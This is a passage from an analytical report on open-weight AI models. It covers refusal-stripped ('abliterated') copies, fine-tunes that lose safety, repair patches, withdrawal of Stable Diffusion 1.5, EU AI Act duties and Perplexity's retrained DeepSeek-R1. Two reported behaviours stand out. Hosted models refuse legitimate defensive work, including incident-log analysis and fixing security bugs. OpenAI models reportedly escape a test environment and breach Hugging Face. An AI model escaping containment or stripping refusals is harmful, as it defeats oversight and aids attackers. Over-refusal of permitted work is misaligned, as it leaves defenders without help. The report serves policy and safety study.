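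Many of the stripped models are small enough to run on a home computer. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters. But people have also stripped much larger models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, two leading Chinese models, advertised as abliterated or unrestricted. The cost of running models this large still limits who can use them, as Tse and colleagues argued, but people who download these versions no longer need to do the stripping themselves.

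Neither of the two large counts measured how soon after a release the first stripped copy appears. Sokhansanj's monthly totals rose after major releases, which suggests that people were waiting for new models to modify. The start-up Abliteration announced a refusal-free version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. The developer, Z.ai, had released the original that same month, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Free versions of other models may well appear faster, since the edit takes little time.

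Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 repositories, with no figure for 837 of them. A single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, points out that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the numbers, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download.

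Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1% of downloads, about 4.3 million, to repositories marked as quantized. But in the same data, an account called mradermacher, which 10a Labs lists as the largest publisher of compressed copies, had over 9.2 million downloads. The study treated repositories without a clear label as uncompressed, so it probably missed many compressed ones. The 10.1% figure may therefore understate home use of stripped models.

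### Ordinary fine-tunes that lost safeguards unnoticed

Searching for "uncensored" won't turn up a customer-service model that accidentally stopped refusing harmful requests. Finding one requires downloading ordinary fine-tunes and testing them. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public fine-tunes of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 sets of questions. The table shows how many points each Llama fine-tune lost relative to Meta's chat version. Negative numbers mean the fine-tune was safer.

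| Copy | Loss on general harmful requests | Loss on requests for help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, before chat training | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 29.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 |

The average loss on general harmful requests was 4.9 points, but that overstates the accidental damage because it includes two other cases. The first model in the table isn't a fine-tune of the chat version, and someone deliberately removed the abliterated model's refusals. The other six lost 3.3 points on average, or 1.1 without Aegis-SFT-DPO, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of their combined loss. The four Qwen copies lost no safety on average, and their main problem was refusing too many harmless requests.

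These losses look far milder than the damage Guo and colleagues caused by training all of a model's weights on harmless examples, although the two teams used different models and tests. Han and Takahashi's sample is also small and far from random, because they chose from well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Makers who document their models carefully may also be more careful about safety, so poorly documented copies could be less safe.

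Oddly, the abliterated copy lost less than Instruct-v2-FC. Perhaps the abliteration worked badly, or the tests are too noisy to distinguish losses of a few points. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up can have surprisingly large effects on safety results. Results also depend on the choice of test. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, describe an earlier audit of released models in which results varied between benchmarks, even within one model family. Similarly, several copies in the table did worse on one kind of request and better on the other.

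The audits show that some public fine-tunes are less safe than the models they came from, but they can't show what share of all fine-tunes are. Estimating that share would take a random sample, preferably one weighted towards widely used models. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers are unaware of the loss of safety, which is plausible but isn't based on a survey.

### Misuse of modified and unmodified models

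The clearest evidence linking particular models to criminal services is already old. It comes from *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a study of services that sold or offered language models for malicious purposes. One, FreedomGPT, used a version of Llama 2 that its maker had openly labelled uncensored. Two others used Pygmalion-13B, an open model with few restrictions. But DarkGPT ran on Davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and the closed Davinci models were better than either open model at writing malicious code and phishing emails. Criminals at that time had little need to remove an open model's safeguards if a hosted model would produce what they wanted.

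More recently, 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for generating malware. Publishing a tool doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. The projects had about 11,600 stars, a form of bookmark, in total, or an average of about seven each, so most of them probably had small audiences.

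NPR reported that one person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. It also reported that someone on a crime forum recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither account shows that a modified model gave useful help. People can run these models offline, so such help would usually leave no record for a developer to inspect.

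The evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks, but there is less evidence about which models were involved. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agency attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers provide unauthorised access to hosted models, so some of the attacks may not have involved an open model.

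Martin doesn't say how many attackers used open models or whether anyone had removed the safeguards from them. Attackers may not have needed to remove them, because the hacking software was originally for authorised security tests, and a model that helps with such tests can help a criminal who makes the same request. If the models were unmodified, better protection against fine-tuning would have made no difference to these attacks.

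Guesses about which model an attacker used can also be wrong. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model had driven the attack, and that it could have been a manipulated hosted model or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had done it after escaping a closed test environment. The incident is therefore not evidence of open-model misuse, though it soon showed that there is legitimate demand for open models.

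### Defenders who needed fewer restrictions

Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. They first sent the material to leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords and keys in the log never left the company.

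Hugging Face names the copy in Z.ai's own repository and mentions no modification, so its staff apparently didn't need a version with the safeguards stripped out. The hosted services may have blocked the requests with separate filters, which GLM-5.2 would not have had on a private server, so it isn't clear how much of the difference lay in the models themselves. Hugging Face also says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises other companies to have a capable model that they can run themselves ready before an attack.

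David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, used a similar case to argue against limits on American models. He said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is one person's account, but in both cases defenders turned to an open model for work that hosted models had refused.

Some customers do want the refusals removed. The start-up Abliteration sells its version of GLM-5.3 for offensive security work and testing other AI systems, and NPR reports that police might use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks. But even Abliteration says its model won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Like the hospital with its toxicology model, these customers want to keep some of the developer's refusals and drop others.

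This complicates the case for resistance, because a hardening method that preserves every refusal would also preserve the mistaken ones, and a security team could no longer remove them with further training.

### Repaired copies in circulation

There is no known case of users replacing a public copy of a model that had its safeguards removed with a repaired version. Existing counts would probably have missed one, because Sokhansanj searched for signs that safeguards had been removed and 10a Labs had no category for repaired models. But people who chose a model because it was labeled "uncensored" would have little use for a repaired version.

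The closest thing to a public repair is a patch that Han and Takahashi tested on the copies they had audited. Roughly reversing abliteration, they find a direction linked to safe behaviour in the original chat model, then package a small weight change that strengthens it. The same file works on any fine-tune of that model, requires no training, and is easy to detach. On the Llama copies, it raised the average safety score on general harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost, with little effect on general ability or on answers to harmless requests. On the Qwen copies, it also improved safety but did more harm to both.

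One file for a whole family of models would suit a hosting site or a company that uses many fine-tunes, because neither would need the original training data. But Han and Takahashi tested the patch themselves and give no evidence that the copies' makers or users adopted it. They also warn that publishing such files is risky, because the same direction can help someone weaken refusals.

Getting repaired models into use would be difficult even if the maker of a stripped model cooperated. The account huihui-ai has published 192 stripped models, and 10a Labs found about 1,800 compressed copies of them on other people's accounts. Replacing all 192 with repaired versions would not change any of those copies.

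## Who can repair, withdraw or replace a released model

Changing a model's weights requires access to the file, so neither huihui-ai nor the companies that trained the original models can change the copies on other people's accounts. Contracts, hosting sites' rules and the law can put pressure on the people who hold them, but most of these work only on people who can be found and have something to lose.

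### Methods that assume somebody is in charge

Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Some harden the model before release. Others work during fine-tuning, for example by mixing refusal examples into the user's training data, and a third group repairs the model afterwards. They observe that the second and third groups require "centralized control over fine-tuning", so these methods mainly suit companies that fine-tune models on their own servers.

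A company that fine-tunes and runs models for its customers can add refusal examples to every customer's data and repair every model before the customer uses it, whether or not the customer wants this. This control isn't perfect. Hossain and colleagues describe training data crafted to make a model harmful without triggering the filters on customers' uploads. But the company can still test the finished model and refuse to run it.

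Nobody can make users of an open-weight model take these steps, but those who want their model's refusals back can choose to.

### What the developer can still do

After release, a developer can publish a corrected version, take down the official download page and warn users. Casper and colleagues think ending support for a model can make it much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

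The developer may also have a licence to enforce, which permits people to use the model on certain terms. If someone breaks those terms, the developer can demand that they stop, or sue them. But it must first find the offending copy, show that the copy descends from its own model, and identify a person in a country whose courts will act. Casper and colleagues suggest that model heritage inference, which compares the weights of two models to work out whether one came from the other, could help with the second step. That step should be easy for an abliterated copy, because the edit leaves most of the original weights nearly unchanged. The other steps are harder, and the developer may never learn of a copy on a home computer.

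Licences therefore work best on established companies, which are the least likely to remove a model's safeguards for criminal use. If the licence lets people modify the model freely, the developer has no claim against someone who only removes its refusals.

A developer that wants to keep more control has to withhold part of the model or restrict how it can be run. Casper and colleagues discuss several ways to do this as stages before a full release. In a split deployment, users run most of the model's layers themselves and the developer runs the rest on its own servers, so the developer can cut off access at any time. This slows the model down, because the two sides must communicate for each word it generates, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. A developer can also publish the model in encrypted form,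 so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. These methods preserve the power to recall a model, but they remove much of what people want from open weights, and none counts as an open-weight release in the usual sense.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A hosting site can delete a model's page, restrict who can download the model or attach a warning. But it has to find the model first, and Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies. Many models stripped of their safeguards are easy to find because their makers advertise them, so they probably remain available more because of the sites' policies than because the sites can't detect them.

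Sites also depend on others to establish who has the rights to a model. *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on Hugging Face, records an early takedown request over Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open image generator. Runway had published the model, Stability AI had funded the work, and the two companies' rights were in dispute. Hugging Face said it didn't know what the companies had agreed. It marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, and the takedown request was later dropped.

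Cloud companies have more direct control over models that run on their machines. OctoML generated images for users of Civitai, a site for sharing image models. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML added a filter after an investigation found that its executives had discussed images that could count as child pornography. The filter blocked even a request for a nude woman. It required no change to the weights, but it applied only to images made on OctoML's servers, so anyone who had downloaded the same models could still use them without it.

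Control by cloud companies matters more for the largest models, because most users have to rent the hardware to run them. A cloud company knows which model it is serving when it offers the model ready-made, but if it only rents out machines, it may not know which models its customers use unless it inspects what they run. Many customers chose open weights to avoid that inspection.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

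In August 2024, Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had identified hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset used to train models such as Stable Diffusion. The problem was in the original model rather than a tampered copy, so there was no earlier, clean version to restore.

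In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), two critics describe asking Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, which had over 6 million downloads in the preceding month, more than any other image generator on the site. A spokesperson didn't answer directly but recommended a safer variant, Safe Stable Diffusion. After the model's page disappeared, Hugging Face said it hadn't removed the model and referred the critics to Runway, which didn't reply. The critics believed their questions had prompted the removal, but nobody confirmed this.

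The model was still available on Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai said it didn't know what the training data contained and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

A community account had uploaded it to Hugging Face again as well by 7 September, within about two weeks. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page for that account showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million by November. The count can fall because it covers only recent downloads. DeepInfra, an inference company, was still offering to run the model in September 2025 on its *stable diffusion v1 5* page. Two smaller re-uploads, ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, were online in July and August 2026.

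The withdrawal caused some inconvenience because many programs fetched the model by the name of its page and stopped working when the page was removed. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone who couldn't download the model asked for access, and another user pointed them to the community copy with the same content.

The main re-upload had less than two-thirds as many downloads in April 2025 as the original had in its last month. The withdrawal may have contributed to the fall, but the model was also about two and a half years old by then and had much better competitors. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that its later models had strong safeguards against abuse images, including filtered training data. Even with a safer replacement available, people still downloaded the old model millions of times a month.

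Hugging Face left the re-uploads online, though identical files are easy to detect automatically. A coordinated removal by Hugging Face, Civitai and the main inference companies would probably have ended access for most casual users. It wouldn't have affected people who had already saved the file, including those using it to make abuse images, who had the strongest reason to keep it.

### Finding a model inside other products

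A company that has built a model into its product controls its own copy, so it can retrain the model, filter its answers or switch to another one. The company's main difficulty may be knowing which model it has.

Two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives raised this concern in a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

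*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) describes the chairmen's report as warning that removing Chinese models, once they are established, would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the chairmen make that claim about foreign technology in general, with Huawei as the main example. On AI models, they write that replacing derivatives "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than locating equipment.

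The shorter estimate seems more realistic for a single product. A company can switch models without replacing physical equipment, although it has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. Across a whole economy, finding where a model is used could take much longer than replacing it, because developers can download the model, adapt and rename it, and pass it on inside other products that don't disclose its origin.

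The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Both measures act on companies, through procurement and regulation, and leave the weights in circulation. The list would be useful even to people who don't share the chairmen's view of China, because if researchers found a backdoor in a popular model from any country, every company with such a list could check whether it was affected. This would remove one of the main obstacles to repair when tampering has been passed downstream.

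### When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". This is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and first makes it available on the EU market under its own name. If a developer uploads its model to a hosting site, the provider is the developer, not the site.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and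 its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's test compares the computing used for the modification, $C_{\text{mod}}$, with the computing used to train the original, $C_{\text{orig}}$. The modifier normally becomes a provider if

$$C_{\text{mod}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}.$$

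If the modifier can't find out or estimate $C_{\text{orig}}$, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

Hardly any of the tampering described so far comes close to the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data needs about $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations. To pass the threshold, a modifier would have to train all its weights on nearly 7 trillion tokens. The long attack on the models with filtered biology data used 305 million tokens, which would be less than a twenty-thousandth of that. Abliteration takes even less computation. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and calls the test forward-looking.

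However, the computing threshold is only an indicator. In principle, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a model that could help with serious cyberattacks arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, so the European Commission could try to treat whoever did it as a provider. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original computing.

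The high threshold makes repair easier, because a company that restores a model's refusals with 50 examples takes on no new duties as a provider, and neither does a hobbyist who publishes the repaired model. A rule strict enough to cover everyone who removes a model's refusals would probably cover people who repair models too, unless it made exceptions based on the purpose of the change.

When a model is fine-tuned on a provider's servers, either the customer or the original provider may count as the modifier under the guidelines, depending on the case. Control over the weights may be an important factor, according to a footnote. The law may then hold the company that can undo the change responsible. By contrast, someone who makes a small modification to an open-weight model controls the copy but has none of a provider's duties.

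This leaves most of the burden on the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third rule for the riskiest models partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals with a few hundred examples. Developers can do little about those modifications after release, so the rule encourages them to do hardening, filtering and worst-case testing beforehand.

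### Exemptions for open models

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on their models. Providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

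Developers may skip some documentation that would help with repair, including documentation of how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found. A company would want this information before deciding whether a damaged copy had returned to normal.

To qualify, a developer must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires companies above a certain number of users to get separate permission. The House chairmen report that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so those models probably don't qualify.

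Developers can include safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out groups. But the Commission describes modification as a right to make changes without payment "or other restrictions", and its safety exception refers to usage. On a plain reading, a developer could forbid people to use its model for cyberattacks and keep the exemptions, but could lose them by forbidding people to remove the model's refusals. This conflict doesn't arise for the most capable models, because they don't qualify for the exemptions.

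### Withdrawal and recall under European law

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

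The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for models. In the amended definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, withdrawal means measures to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available, and recall means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it.

A provider can easily withdraw or recall a model that runs only on its own servers. If the weights are open, it can withdraw the model by deleting the official page, which stops new downloads from there and discourages careful companies from adopting the model. But it can't fully recall the model. It can ask people to delete their copies, but it can't disable those copies or check whether people complied.

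The Commission can also make this request only to providers. If Runway's case arose under these rules, the people who re-uploaded the model would probably not be providers, since they neither developed it nor had it developed. Article 93 gives the Commission no obvious power over them, though other laws might apply to them, especially if the model itself were illegal to distribute.

Authorities have a better chance of getting a faulty model out of a regulated product. *Article 83* lets national authorities restrict, recall or withdraw a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, if its provider fails to correct formal faults like missing documentation. The company selling the software would have to act even if the model's weights remained available elsewhere. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules,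 so this route is less developed than the one for general-purpose models.

### One party's repair and another's tampering

Everyone so far has had to know what a model should go back to. In the case of DeepSeek-R1, the parties disagree about that.

Perplexity released its retrained version of R1 in February 2025. Its *R1 1776* page describes the purpose as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship and calls the result unbiased, accurate and factual. eWeek quotes the company as saying it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's "bias and censorship". Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, and human and AI judges checked for evasive answers.

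Technically, this is very close to removing safeguards. Perplexity identified topics on which the model refused or gave an official line, then trained it to answer. Suppose the original refused 800 of 1,000 such questions and the retrained version refused 20. Compared with the model DeepSeek released, the retrained version answers 98% of forbidden questions instead of 20%, which would make the retraining a very successful attack. The same results would count as a repair if the reference is a model that answers factual questions about Chinese politics, since mistaken refusals fell from 80% to 2%.

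Some users took the opposite view from Perplexity. In titles of discussions on the model's page, listed on a Hugging Face profile, they accused the company of adding biased content about China. A few angry titles are weak evidence of how the model behaves, but they show that people disputed the reference state.

Governments also dispute what a model's reference state should be. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb about its use of Alibaba's Qwen models, the House Homeland Security Committee cites an earlier finding that Chinese models "covertly censor and manipulate information pursuant to Chinese law". If the law requires this behaviour, a Chinese developer may not be free to adopt Perplexity's reference state. A hosting site that restored every altered copy of R1 to its developer's settings would bring the censorship back.

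Perplexity could not have removed the censorship from DeepSeek-R1 if the model had been perfectly hardened against modification. Resistance preserves whatever behavior the developer trained into a model, whereas recovery lets somebody change that behavior later, for better or worse.

DeepSeek and Perplexity presumably agree on some refusals, such as refusing to help someone make a nerve agent. A developer could try to protect only the refusals that have wide support across countries and leave the others easy to change. Data filtering comes closest to this because it applies to chosen subjects. Most of the hardening methods tested so far protect refusals in general or block training altogether, so they can't easily protect a refusal about nerve agents without also protecting one about Tiananmen Square.

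### Who should have control

The argument for leaving control with the developer is strongest for accidental faults. When OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version in 2025, it corrected the fault for all users at once, including those who didn't know about it. Developers of hosted models can also watch for misuse, and regulators know whom to contact.

But the fault had also reached users through central control. OpenAI's update changed the model for everyone, and a user who preferred the old version couldn't simply keep it. Someone with a downloaded copy could have tested the new version first and declined it.

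Casper and colleagues count decentralised control among the main benefits of open weights. The release of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Users can also correct faults that the developer won't correct, as Perplexity set out to do, or isn't allowed to correct.

Holding a copy also protects users against the developer's later decisions. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A company that had already downloaded one would keep it, for the same reason that Stable Diffusion 1.5 could not be withdrawn, though the company might get no more updates.

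A serious weakness of user control is that it can't be limited to responsible users. Once the weights are public, a person planning a fraud has the same freedom as a hospital or a researcher. For models whose worst misuse would be limited, independence from the developer may justify that risk. The risk is much harder to accept for a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the important decision in that case is whether to release the weights at all.

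Some practical benefits of central control are possible without it. Developers could publish security notices for their models, and hosting sites could forward them to everyone who downloaded a copy while logged in. Users would still be free to ignore them. The notices wouldn't stop anyone from deliberately removing safeguards, but they would reach many people whose copies were accidentally damaged or tampered with, and who might never hear of the problem today.

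### Adapting society instead of the model

If nobody can repair every copy of a released model, people can still prepare for the harm that unrepaired copies might do. Bernardi and colleagues develop this idea in a paper on adaptation to advanced AI, summarised in the post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that safeguards on models will never be enough, because capable models are getting cheaper to build, safeguards fail or can be removed, and many dangerous abilities are also useful.

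"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path from an AI system to its effects on the world into five steps. Most safety work acts on the early steps, by preventing dangerous capabilities from being developed or spreading. Adaptation acts on the later steps in three ways: avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing harm, and remedy reduces the damage after harm occurs.

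The post uses the example of an AI that writes convincing phishing emails. Visible enforcement of fraud laws would discourage some criminals from using it. Better spam filters and greater public awareness would protect the recipients, and insurance could compensate those who still lost money.

Suppose criminals send a million emails, 10% get past the filters, and one in a thousand of those fools its recipient. That makes 100 victims. If a model stripped of its safeguards lets the criminals send ten times as many equally convincing emails, the number of victims rises to 1,000. A filter that lets through only 2% reduces it to 200, and a public campaign that halves the share of people who are fooled brings it back to 100, even though the model is as dangerous as before. These defences also work against emails written with a hosted model or by hand, so nobody has to know which model a criminal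 used.

Bernardi and colleagues compare this with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to factors such as seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is encouraging, but by then cars had been in wide use for decades and a great many people had died.

There may be less time with AI. According to the House report, an American AI company found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It was about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The chairmen add that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Banks, hospitals and software companies had those five months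 to strengthen their defences before anyone could download a similar capability. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital may not be able to replace old equipment that no longer gets updates.

The strongest objection is that some harms can't be undone. Insurance can return stolen money, with other customers paying for it, but it can't bring back people who die in an epidemic. Once people have shared synthetic abuse images, nobody can find and delete every copy, and the same is true of the weights used to make them. IEEE Spectrum describes offenders using existing abuse images to generate new ones of the same children, who are victimized again each time the pictures circulate.

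This objection applies mainly to remedy. Avoidance and defence act before the harm and can still help with the worst dangers. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and governments can prepare to develop vaccines quickly. But these measures would have to work nearly every time because a single failure could be catastrophic, whereas a spam filter that misses 2% of its targets is still very useful. People who had no part in deciding to release the model would also pay most of the cost of these measures.
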